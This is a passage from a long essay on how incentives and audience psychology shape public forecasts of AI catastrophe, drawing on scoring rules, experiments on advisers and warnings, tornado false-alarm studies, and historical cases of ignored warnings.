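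A small chance of being checked does not by itself remove the incentive to forecast honestly. Lehmann notes that researchers could ask for the odds that each of ten studies will replicate and then repeat only one of them, and forecasters would still do best to answer honestly. That works if a forecast is equally likely to be checked whether it turns out right or wrong. Forecasts about extinction don't meet this condition, because nobody would be left to check them if extinction happened.

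The incentive to state a probability near zero weakens if the disaster leaves survivors. After many events that count as AI catastrophe in the broad sense, such as mass death, people could still remember who had said what. A forecaster then does best to announce the probability of catastrophe given that somebody will be around to judge her forecast. If she believes the probability of catastrophe is 20%, and thinks half of the possible catastrophes would leave an audience that still cared, her best announcement is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%.

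Audiences push the announced probability up if they reward warnings before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster values the attention she gets for each percentage point she announces as much as a 0.004 improvement in her Brier score, and she is scored only if humanity survives. If she believes the probability of catastrophe is p, her best announcement is 0.2/(1 − p). She does best to announce about 20% if she believes 1%, and 40% if she believes 50%. In both cases her best announcement would be zero without the attention, or if the audience rewarded reassurance instead.

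### Why experts seldom say that nobody can know

Some experts may have no view worth reporting. In 2020, the economist Backus and the political scientist Little published a model of why such experts are reluctant to admit it. The experts in the model want to seem competent, and some of the questions they face are impossible to answer.

Suppose half of the experts are competent and half of the yes-or-no questions are unanswerable. A competent expert knows the answer to every answerable question and recognises the unanswerable ones. An incompetent expert never knows the answer and can't tell whether a question is answerable. If all experts were candid, competent ones would say "I don't know" half the time and incompetent ones would always say it. An expert who doesn't know is therefore tempted to guess, because admitting it would lower the audience's belief in her competence from 50% to 33%,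 while a definite answer would raise it to 100%.

The temptation to guess remains even if the answers are checked later. A guess is right half the time, and an audience that expects candour will take a right answer as proof of competence and a wrong one as proof of incompetence. On average, the audience will put the chance that the guesser is competent at 50%, which is still higher than 33%.

Backus and Little contrast this check, which they call state validation, with difficulty validation, where the audience learns whether anyone could have known the answer. A confident reply to an unanswerable question then exposes a bluffer, because a competent expert would have said "I don't know." In the example, competent experts under difficulty validation admit ignorance whenever they face an unanswerable question. Incompetent experts, who can't tell which kind of question they face, admit ignorance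 about half the time and guess the rest.

State validation of an extinction forecast will not come in time to be useful, but difficulty validation could, because it requires only agreement on whether anybody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect attempt to provide it by arguing that such estimates rest on no special knowledge, but other researchers dispute this. Until they agree, a person who declines to give a number risks looking less informed than someone who says 10% or 0.1%. In the model, experts therefore have a reason to give a figure, but no reason to prefer a high or low one.

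It's also hard to express ignorance as a probability. If someone says 50% because she has no idea, a listener whose own estimate is 1% will hear it as a warning.

### Paying people according to what others report

Economists have designed payments that depend on what other people report, so they can be made without knowing the outcome. The crudest version pays people for agreeing. Lehmann describes a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish that rewarded two players when they gave a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type just "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. An AI researcher rewarded for agreement would likewise have a reason to leave out unusual evidence.

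Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a method called peer prediction that avoids this problem. They were mainly concerned with product reviews and academic refereeing, but they also mention outcomes that come too late to motivate anyone. In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. Even after a bad experience, a buyer should think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one, so paying her for agreeing with the next buyer would lead her to report a good experience.

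Under peer prediction, the organiser converts her report into a forecast of what another buyer will report, then grades that forecast with a proper scoring rule. If she reports "bad", he forecasts a 54% chance that the other buyer will say "good", and if she reports "good", he forecasts 71%. She believes the chance is 54%, so she does best to report "bad". Her expected logarithmic score, where higher is better, is −0.69 if she does so and −0.75 if she lies.

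The organiser must know everyone's shared prior and how experiences relate to quality, and the buyer must expect others to be honest. If everybody says "good" regardless of their experience, each scores −0.34, which is better than they would score if everyone were honest, and nobody would gain by being the first to tell the truth.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, scores respondents without the organiser needing to know the prior. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. She gets points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of researchers put the risk of AI catastrophe above 10%, when everyone had predicted that 20% would. That answer scores the logarithm of 0.3/0.2, or about 0.41, while the opposite answer loses 0.13.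 Respondents can expect to score best by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so each expects the rest to underestimate how common her view is. The proof assumes that respondents share a prior, reason correctly from it and expect each other to be truthful.

Neither method verifies the risk itself. If every researcher relied on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, their honest answers would predict one another well and earn good payments, whether the mistake had made them too worried or too calm. At best these methods could reveal what people privately believe, which would help check Coxon's claim that senior researchers voice more fear in private than to the press. But the payment would have to outweigh any harm respondents might suffer for being candid, and Lehmann's framework assumes that they care only about the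 reward, not about what anyone does with their answers.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and concluded that he could not yet recommend using them, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. He blames this weak record mainly on complexity, since respondents who can't see how their answers turn into money have no incentive to change them. Some results are encouraging, however. Atanasov and colleagues found in 2025 that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

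## Do audiences reward confident, extreme or frightening estimates?

Real listeners, unlike the audiences in the economists' models, also notice how sure a forecaster sounds and whether she is warning them. Psychologists have measured the effects of both in experiments about share prices, strangers' body weight, washing machines and volcanoes. None of the experiments described here used a message about AI, and some of the results apply to extinction estimates much better than others.

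### A preference for extreme probabilities

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities that matched the results reasonably well. The other was overconfident, giving probabilities more extreme than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two of the experiments also showed that an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought she was. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic, a habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge.

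*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) summarises another reason, which Keren and Teigen suggested in 2001. Probabilities near 0 or 1 distinguish more sharply between possible outcomes, especially when the question is yes or no. A 90% chance that a stock will rise is much more useful to an investor deciding what to do than a 55% chance.

Whether humanity goes extinct is a yes-or-no question, so a forecaster who says 1% is as sure of the answer as one who says 99%, and one who says 50% is the least sure. Hardly anyone says 99%, so if the preference for extreme probabilities extends to AI, it should mostly help reassurers, whose figures are close to zero, and hurt people who say 10% or 50%. But a listener might hear "10%" as a confident claim that the danger is real, in which case the preference would help warners too.

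### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can sound confident while giving an uncertain forecast. Gaertig and Simmons studied the two separately in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range of outcomes, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another.

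According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice, and most chose the adviser who included some uncertainty. The one exception was that they disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added the word "probably".

These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone's because the studies made different comparisons. Price and Stone had students choose between two advisers who both gave probabilities, and the students preferred the one whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions, and found no penalty for the probabilities. Audiences may therefore rate a commentator who says "10%" no lower than one who says "it won't happen", provided she doesn't add that she has no idea. They could still prefer a commentator who says "1%",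 because that probability is more extreme.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people tended to follow a numerical forecast more often when the adviser put a confidence interval around it. The pattern appeared in all but one of their studies, though the difference was not always statistically significant. A range of probabilities is harder to interpret than a range of, say, temperatures, so this finding may not mean that a p(doom) of "5 to 30%" will persuade more people than "15%". Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, review earlier research on probability ranges and describe it as mixed. In some studies people found ranges more honest or more useful than single figures, while in others they understood ranges less well or saw no difference in credibility.

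### What happens once errors become visible

In studies of hypothetical eyewitnesses, Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 and 2008 that an error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a hesitant one's. Sah and colleagues then tested whether listeners keep trusting confident advisers when they can't easily learn about such errors.

In their second experiment, 377 people, most of them students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. For each of five photographs, the adviser gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which was about 95% for some advisers and about 30% for others. Half of the advisers were always right and half were always wrong. One group learned after each photograph how close the adviser had been, another never learned, and a third could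 pay to find out.

| Adviser | Credibility rating if listeners saw the errors | Credibility rating if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and always right | 4.41 | 3.54 |
| Unsure and always right | 4.27 | 3.20 |
| Confident and always wrong | 2.39 | 3.54 |
| Unsure and always wrong | 2.98 | 3.20 |

The right-hand column gives one average for all the confident advisers and one for all the unsure ones, because participants who never saw the answers could not tell good advisers from bad. The gap between 3.54 and 3.20 is about half a standard deviation. The effect on what these participants did was larger, as they moved their own estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's.

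When listeners could see the errors, a good adviser gained only 0.14 points from being confident, too little to distinguish from chance, and a bad one lost 0.59. An adviser who didn't know which kind she was would need to be about 81% sure she was good to expect a benefit from confidence. The first experiment, with 184 participants, also gave everyone feedback and found a larger gain for good advisers, which lowers that threshold to about 65%. If listeners never see the errors, even an adviser who is always wrong benefits from confidence.

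The participants who could pay for feedback seldom did. Feedback cost one lottery ticket, and a perfect estimate earned two. Participants with an unsure adviser bought feedback for about 32% of the photographs, compared with 13% for those with a confident adviser. By the ratings in the table, an adviser who was always wrong would gain from sounding confident unless her listeners checked her at least 37% of the time. Confidence did not significantly raise credibility ratings in this group, but it still made advisers more persuasive. Among participants who never bought feedback, a confident adviser moved estimates 83% of the way to her own figure, while an unsure one moved them 42%. Confidence made no difference among those who did buy feedback.

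People who hear extinction estimates are in the same position as the group that never learned the answers, so that group's result carries over best. It applies equally to someone who is sure there is no danger and someone who is sure of disaster. The advisers in Sah and colleagues' study also resembled AI insiders in that listeners believed they had seen something others hadn't. But listeners had no reason to suspect those advisers of an ulterior motive, and presumably few had strong opinions about a stranger's weight. People who already hold a view on AI may be much harder to persuade.

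### Why warnings are easier to believe than promises

People also tend to find a statement more believable when it describes a hazard than when it describes a benefit. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one about a hazard and one about a benefit. The versions were logically equivalent, much as "5% of heart attacks are lethal" is equivalent to "95% of heart attacks are not lethal". They told 202 volunteers that the statements came from the news media and asked how likely each was to be true on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.74 for hazards and 4.34 for benefits. In a second study with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16. Fessler and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.55 and 0.58, but their published means and standard deviations imply about 0.48 in both studies.

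They explain the difference by comparing people to smoke detectors. A sensible designer accepts some false alarms because they are only a nuisance, while a detector that stays silent during a fire can lead to deaths. People who wrongly believe that a plant is poisonous only miss a meal, but they may die if they wrongly doubt it. This reasoning doesn't extend to claims about benefits, because missing a real opportunity may be more or less harmful than chasing a false one. The argument also assumes that precautions do little harm, which is disputed for AI because slowing development could delay medical advances. Even so, a mental habit that evolved in response to dangers like poisonous plants might still affect how people judge claims about AI.

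By this logic, people should believe "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" more readily than "a 90% chance that it doesn't", even though the two forecasts are the same. However, people who offer reassurance about AI usually claim that there is no danger, which is different from promising a benefit. Fessler and colleagues cite earlier research closer to this case, which found that people were more likely to believe reports that a product was dangerous than reports that it was safe.

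Fessler and colleagues also found that the bias was stronger in people who see the world as dangerous, but the relationship was very weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.08). Differences in how dangerous people think the world is can therefore explain little of why some audiences welcome warnings about AI and others dismiss them.

Frightening claims also spread easily. When Fessler and colleagues had students classify 220 popular urban legends, hazards came up about three times as often as benefits. Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer had people pass information along a chain. According to their abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2017) reproduced, people preferred to pass on information about threats, even when the threats were presented as very unlikely. If this holds for AI, someone who says 2% may get nearly as much attention as someone who says 20%, as long as both are talking about human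 extinction.

### Seeming competent by mentioning a danger

In an earlier study, *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) tested whether warning of a threat makes a person seem more competent. They showed participants pairs of nearly identical product descriptions by two writers and asked which writer was more competent. In one pair, both writers described a guided trek in the Amazon, but one mentioned leeches that can cause serious burns where the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers.

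Of the 111 people whose answers counted in the first study, 73% chose the writer who mentioned the leeches and 22% chose the other. For a computer program that might damage the hard disk, the split was 69% to 26%. For a stew that would turn bitter if it simmered too long, it was 56% to 41%. Boyer and Parren compared these figures with a chance level of one third because "don't know" was a third option. Hardly anyone chose it, so one half is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the stew result could easily be due to chance, but the other two are strong. A second study, with 129 people, replaced the neutral sentences with negative ones that mentioned no danger, such as a remark that the program's manual was very complicated. Between 60% and 73% chose the writer who mentioned a danger, so a generally negative tone does not explain the effect.

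The advantage depends on having someone to compare the warner with. In another study, 69 people read the descriptions one after the other. They rated the first about equally useful whether or not it contained a warning (5.4 and 5.5 out of 7). The warning raised the rating only among people who had already read a description without one. People also rated a neutral description somewhat lower when it followed a warning, as if its writer had been negligent, although that drop could be chance. In a debate about AI, then, a warner should look best beside an opponent who ignores the danger. Boyer and Parren did not test an opponent who describes the danger and explains why it is unlikely.

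They also compared a warning with no warning, not a large risk with a small one. Their results therefore give a commentator a reason to mention extinction, but don't show whether it is better to say 50% than 5%.

A more serious difficulty in applying this to AI is that Boyer and Parren tested dangers that were easy to believe. That probably explains why their result is the opposite of what Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts, which is that an audience lowers its opinion of anyone who reports a danger it thinks improbable. Boyer and Parren chose familiar products because they expected many participants to reject outlandish claims out of hand. They suspect that more serious threats would have an equal or stronger effect, but only on people who accept that the threat is real. A warning about extinction may therefore make the speaker seem competent to listeners who find it plausible, and foolish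 to those who don't.

### Why people may dislike a warner they think competent

In the last of Boyer and Parren's studies, 68 people judged which of two writers was more competent, more honest and more pleasant. They tended to choose the writer who mentioned danger as more competent and the other as more pleasant. They showed no clear overall preference on honesty.

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) found in 11 experiments that people dislike bearers of bad news even when they know the messenger is not to blame. In the first experiment, as described in The Psychologist, participants could win an extra $2 depending on whether a research assistant drew an odd or an even number from a hat. The assistant then handed the number to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost found the colleague relatively unlikeable. Other experiments showed that the dislike did not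 extend to bystanders and was distinct from the effect of hearing something one disagrees with.

John and colleagues think people try to make sense of chance events by attributing intentions to whoever is nearest. Participants who disliked the messenger more were more likely to believe she had bad motives. Participants disliked her more when the bad news was unexpected, and less when they knew she meant well.

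That explains how a warner can seem competent and still be disliked. Listeners judge her competence by how much she seems to know, and pointing out a danger that others missed suggests that she knows more. How much they like her depends partly on how her news makes them feel and on what they think she wants. Someone who works for an AI company may therefore seem more competent but be liked less, because her position suggests both inside knowledge and a financial motive. But John and colleagues designed their messengers to be innocent, whereas a warner chooses to speak and may benefit from it, so some suspicion of her is reasonable.

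Someone who says AI catastrophe is unlikely brings good news and should be easier to like. That does not make her more credible, since Boyer and Parren's participants thought the pleasant writer was less competent. Whether likability or competence matters more depends on the reward. A journalist looking for an expert has little need to like her, but colleagues who work with her every day need to.

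### Saying 5% or 95% and seeming to be wrong

When forecasters give probabilities, the less likely outcome will sometimes happen, and listeners may treat this as a mistake. Jenkins and colleagues told 291 people about an erupting volcano. An expert had described the lava travelling 3.5 kilometres as "unlikely", as having a "20% likelihood", or with both expressions in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had travelled further than that, and rated her again.

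Her credibility fell with every wording, but most after "unlikely" and least after "20% likelihood". Wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in her loss of credibility and 22% of the variation in how correct people thought she had been. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" reduced her credibility significantly more than the number alone. In two further experiments, a numerical range limited the loss about as well as a single figure. None of the three experiments found that wording reliably affected her credibility before the outcome, which counts against Shendruk's suggestion that a figure such as 10% gains authority just by sounding scientific.

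To explain the result, Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" makes people think about the event not happening, while "20%" makes them think about it happening. Earlier studies also found that many people take "unlikely" to mean nearly impossible. Jenkins (2018) proposed a more general version, in which listeners check whether a forecaster's wording pointed toward what actually happened.

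If that is right, a forecaster who says 5% should be judged less harshly when the event happens than one who says "very unlikely". A forecaster who says 95% has no such advantage over one who says "very likely" when the event doesn't happen, because both expressions point towards the event. The 5% and 95% forecasts would each get a Brier score of 0.9025 in these cases, but listeners might well be harsher on the forecaster who said 95%.

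If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to reassess a person who had put the chance at 5%. People could reassess forecasters after a smaller AI disaster, and an executive who had called such a disaster "unlikely" would probably lose more credibility than one who had said 20%.

Jenkins's idea also implies an odd risk for people who give low but worrying figures. Suppose someone says in 2026 that there is a 5% chance of AI killing everyone by 2036, and in 2036 everyone is still alive. She thought survival was 19 times as likely as extinction, but listeners may remember a false alarm because her wording focused on extinction. If she had said that humanity had a 95% chance of surviving, she would have expressed the same belief and would seem to have been right.

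## Do false alarms make people stop listening, and why are true warnings ignored?

People may stop listening to a forecaster after a false alarm, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The name comes from Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who shouted "wolf" for fun so often that nobody came when a wolf appeared. In Greek myth, the Trojan princess Cassandra correctly foresaw the fall of her city, but Apollo had cursed her so that nobody would believe her. When someone warns of AI catastrophe, opponents can compare them to the boy and supporters can compare them to Cassandra long before anyone knows whether the warning is right.

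### False alarms in the laboratory

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the fable of the boy who cried wolf in a series of experiments, which he collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In the simplest ones, he told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off and then warned them again, and they showed less fear the second time. Later experiments added time pressure, ways for people to protect themselves, and explanations of why the first alarm had been false.

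Breznitz measured fear partly by heart rate, which is an imperfect guide to belief. *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, by Hess and Breznitz, reports an earlier experiment in which 96 people waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due, and their heart rates then showed less fear, though they had no reason to think the shock any less likely. Someone who is calmer at a second warning may therefore still believe it and take shelter.

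LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alarms affect people's decisions. Their 354 participants repeatedly chose whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Participants followed the advice moderately less when it had produced more false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, which suggests that people follow a forecaster's advice about as often when the forecaster is a little too quick to warn.

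### Tornado warnings and the people who hear them

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes that struck areas with different shares of false alarms, controlling for the tornadoes' strength and how much notice people had. Increases of one standard deviation in that share were associated with 12 to 29% more deaths, but casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

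In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of each event what they had done. Residents of counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. But a county's ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. Either people respond to false alarms without keeping count, or these counties differ in some other way that affects behavior.

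The largest of these surveys, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), covered more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no cry-wolf effect. On average, participants thought 39% of local warnings were false alarms, while the true figure in their counties averaged 87 to 88%. The correlation between perceived and actual false alarm rates was about 0.01. The actual rate did not predict whether people had taken shelter or collected supplies. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have done so, with odds about 0.8% higher for each extra percentage point.

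That last result may arise because taking shelter makes people notice false alarms, rather than the reverse. Someone who spends half an hour in a cupboard and then finds that no tornado came will remember the false alarm, while a neighbour who ignored the siren may not. In 2017, Jauernic and van den Broeke found the opposite pattern, in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

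Lim and colleagues found no effect of the actual false-alarm ratio, but this is also weaker evidence than the size of their survey suggests. The average participant's county had received only about a dozen warnings in five years, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. Residents therefore had little chance to learn the ratio, and the study was mostly comparing counties with similar ratios. Its estimates are still consistent with a modest cry-wolf effect.

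The studies also disagree because people and forecasters count false alarms differently. If a tornado touches down in the warned area but ten miles from someone's house, the National Weather Service counts the warning as correct. But Trainor and colleagues found that some residents call a warning false if their own property was never at risk.

Tornado warnings also take little time to obey, which may limit how much people resent them. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, or less than an hour per person each year. When Lim and colleagues asked how people felt after a false alarm, relief and gratitude rose sharply and anger did not change. But the small burden cannot be the whole explanation, because evacuating before a hurricane is far more expensive,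 and Dow and Cutter still found in 1998 that false alarms did not significantly affect people's decisions to evacuate again.

Residents can also follow on the news how a hurricane turned away, but the National Weather Service has no official way of telling people that a tornado warning was false, or why. People who know why the danger passed have less reason to blame the forecaster.

Tornado forecasters have recently adopted "a higher threshold for warning," though their skill has not changed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. As a result, they raise fewer false alarms, but they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

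### How many false alarms a good warning system produces

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100. If the chance of disaster is p, the precaution saves 100p on average, so it is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. About 99 in 100 warnings given at a risk of just over 1% will be false alarms.

For example, suppose that over 1,000 days the risk of disaster is 30% on ten days, 3% on ninety days and 0.1% on the remaining 900, which gives an average of 6.6 disasters. If everybody obeys the warnings and the precaution always works, the possible rules compare as follows.

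| When forecasters warn | Warnings | Share that are false alarms | Disasters without warning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | none | 6.6 | 660 |
| Only at 30% | 10 | 70% | 3.6 | 370 |
| At 3% or more | 100 | 94% | 0.9 | 190 |
| Every day | 1,000 | 99% | 0 | 1,000 |

The best rule produces false alarms 94% of the time. A forecaster who warned only on the ten most dangerous days would have a better-looking record, but the public would pay almost twice as much.

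A cry-wolf effect reduces the advantage of warning often. But even if people obeyed every warning under the stricter rule, which issues fewer of them, the looser rule would still be better as long as people obeyed more than 62% of its warnings. A high false alarm ratio is therefore poor evidence that forecasters are doing their job badly, unless we also know what the precaution costs and how many people have stopped listening.

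### A catastrophe that can happen only once

The calculation works because the same people face the same choice on many days, and the few disasters they avoid outweigh all the wasted precautions. Human extinction can happen at most once, so nobody will be able to calculate a false alarm ratio for warnings about it.

The figures of 1 and 100 have no agreed counterpart for AI either. If someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any precaution, and the rule no longer helps to choose between warnings. If the loss is finite, the threshold depends on how well the precaution works. Salt reliably melts ice, but nobody knows how much a given restriction on AI would reduce the risk. If a precaution removes only a tenth of the danger, the probability needed to justify it is ten times as high, or 10% in the example. People who agree on the probability of AI catastrophe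 can therefore still disagree about whether to act.

Tornado warnings also expire within hours, so people soon know which ones were false. If someone warns that AI may kill everyone within ten years, one year without a catastrophe does not make the warning a false alarm, though listeners may feel that it does.

### Giving a number instead of sounding an alarm

A forecaster who sounds an alarm has to choose one probability threshold for everybody. Someone who can shelter in their basement should act at a much lower probability than a hospital that would have to move its patients. If the forecaster gives the probability instead, each can decide whether to act, and neither needs to see the forecast as a mistake if nothing happens.

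Experiments suggest that stating probabilities in warnings preserves trust. When LeClerc and Joslyn added the probability of freezing to the forecast, participants followed the advice more and made better decisions. Adding the probability helped more than slightly reducing false alarms. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) presents including probabilities as a way to get the public to take storm warnings seriously.

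In another laboratory game with costs and losses, players became less likely to follow flat recommendations to take precautions after false alarms, because the recommendations had sounded more certain than they were. Probabilities were better at getting players to take precautions, while flat recommendations were better at getting them to do nothing when that was the right choice. Forecasts that gave both had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the risk led to the recommendation was not an effective substitute for giving the probability.

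This supports stating a probability of AI catastrophe rather than simply announcing that disaster is coming or that there is nothing to fear. But the players in these games made repeated decisions and could see over time that the numbers were reliable, whereas people who hear extinction estimates have to trust them without that experience.

### Israel before the Yom Kippur War

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had begun a general mobilisation only that morning. Israeli intelligence officers had watched both armies gather for days. Their chief, Eli Zeira, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. People who held this belief, which Israelis later called "the Concept", assumed that the Egyptian troops along the Suez Canal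 were on another exercise.

Warnings came from several sources. King Hussein of Jordan had warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, in late September. In early October a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass on his report.

Israel had reacted to similar signs that spring, when the army raised its readiness at considerable expense and no war came. Zeira had thought war unlikely then too, and the quiet summer seemed to prove him right. But the quiet summer was weak evidence, because even with a 20% chance of war, there would have been no war four times in five. The summer would also have been quiet if Egypt had put off an attack because Israel was ready.

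In this case, a false alarm made a true warning harder to believe. The case also shows how much credibility someone can gain from a single correct reassurance. After the war, a commission of inquiry led by the judge Shimon Agranat blamed military intelligence for holding on to the Concept despite contrary evidence.

### Madoff and the warning that somebody could have checked

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money, until it collapsed in December 2008. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst from Boston, had been telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for years that the fund was a fraud. One of his reasons was that Madoff claimed to trade more options than existed in the market.

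Two former White House security officials, Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, tell Markopolos's story in *Warnings* (2017), a book about ignored experts. They have given different explanations for the SEC's failure. Clarke told Big Think that Markopolos brought formulas and charts to lawyers who could not follow them. Eddy told the podcaster James Altucher that the lawyers thought Markopolos was obnoxious.

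Bayesian Investor, a professional investor, doubts that the SEC ignored warnings about Madoff because its staff did not understand the mathematics. *Book review* (2018) points out that many finance experts already distrusted Madoff and could have suggested simple ways to catch him. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that its staff had never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff's trades were real. The review adds that Madoff was skilled enough to have become rich legally, so he did not look like a typical con man. The SEC's staff probably thought fraud was unlikely from the start, and an audience with that view tends to doubt the person who brings the warning.

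Some true warnings are heeded. Managers at one Japanese nuclear site believed a warning about tsunamis and protected the plant, while others ignored similar warnings before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The only difference Bayesian Investor could find in a book's account of these cases was that the person who was believed seemed more confident, or perhaps louder. If so, the managers made the right decision, but possibly for a poor reason.

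### Clarke and Eddy's test for a true Cassandra

Clarke and Eddy admit that people predict doom all the time and that most of these people deserve to be ignored. They studied seven past episodes, from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait to the 2008 financial crisis, and drew up 24 criteria, under four headings, for identifying the exceptions.

The first heading covers the warner. Clarke says a typical Cassandra is a recognised expert who has never predicted a disaster before. She relies on data, often from a programme she runs herself, and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. When people ignore her she becomes more insistent, which puts them off further. The second heading covers decision-makers, who may have other plans, lack the expertise to judge the warning or assume that somebody else is responsible. The third covers the issue, which may be complex, enormous or without precedent.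 The last covers whether critics dispute the warner's data or dismiss her out of hand. Clarke and Eddy combine these factors into a "Cassandra Coefficient", meant to show how likely a warning is to be both accurate and at risk of being ignored.

Many of the criteria bear only on whether a warning will be ignored, not on whether it is correct. An unprecedented disaster is hard to believe in whether or not it is coming, and busy officials neglect mistaken warnings as well as correct ones. The criterion about critics can even protect a warner from fair criticism. The climate scientist James Hansen predicts a faster rise in sea level than the United Nations' climate panel does, and some colleagues object that he is making leaps of faith. Clarke calls their attitude "scientific reticence" and argues that conclusive data would arrive too late. Hansen may well be right, but anyone who predicts an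 unprecedented disaster could answer critics the same way.

A more basic problem is that all seven past episodes ended in disaster, so they can't be used to estimate how many mistaken experts would also meet the criteria. Suppose 1,000 experts are warning of different disasters and ten of them are right. If nine of those ten meet the criteria, but so do a fifth of the mistaken experts, the test will pick out 207 people, of whom only nine, or about 4%, are right. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader of Clarke's essay in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, raised a related objection. He wrote that he could start a blog for every major city predicting an economic collapse there, and would be right about a few of them without being a genius.

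Even so, 4% is four times the rate among all 1,000 experts and above the 1% threshold in the earlier example. If the first step is only to examine each warning more closely, listening to all 207 people could be worthwhile. Clarke proposes a National Warning Office in the White House to do this kind of work, and Bayesian Investor thinks it would be cheap enough to try.

The criteria are also hard to apply consistently. Clarke and Eddy derived them partly from the Madoff case, but when Bayesian Investor applied them to that case, only ten of the 24 clearly supported the warning. He concluded that the criteria would have given it fairly low priority, though he expects that Clarke and Eddy would score it differently.

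The bank analyst Meredith Whitney correctly warned about Citigroup in 2007 and received death threats for it, as she recalled in InvestmentNews' *Meredith Whitney was wrong about munis* (2018). In December 2010 she said on television that American cities and states could default on hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds, with many of the defaults coming within twelve months. Investors withdrew record sums from municipal bond funds. Defaults in 2011 came to less than $1 billion (Cendrowski, 2011, *Municipal bond meltdown*). *Meredith Whitney was right* (McDonald, 2012) defended her in March 2012, but people in the bond market were still ridiculing the forecast in 2018.

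In 2010 Whitney was a recognised expert who relied on data and already had one famous success. That success drew attention to her second warning but did not make it correct. By Clarke's description it should have counted slightly against her, since his typical Cassandra has never predicted a disaster before. That criterion screens out people who predict a new disaster every year, but it also excludes the track record that would help most in judging someone's warning.

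Zeira, a reassurer, also met some of the criteria. He was a recognised expert with access to the best data, and he was sure of his analysis. Expertise and conviction therefore cannot distinguish someone whose warning is correct from a confident reassurer.

*Warnings* also profiles Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent his career arguing that an AI much more intelligent than people would probably destroy humanity. In a 2017 article for GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy call him "a divisive figure" and ask whether he is a modern Cassandra, but in the book they let readers decide. He fits their description of a Cassandra as someone who feels personally responsible and carries on when others object, but he meets their requirement for data much less well. No superintelligent system existed to study, and he told them that nobody knew whether one was five, forty or sixty years away. His case rested on reasoning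 about what such a system would do.

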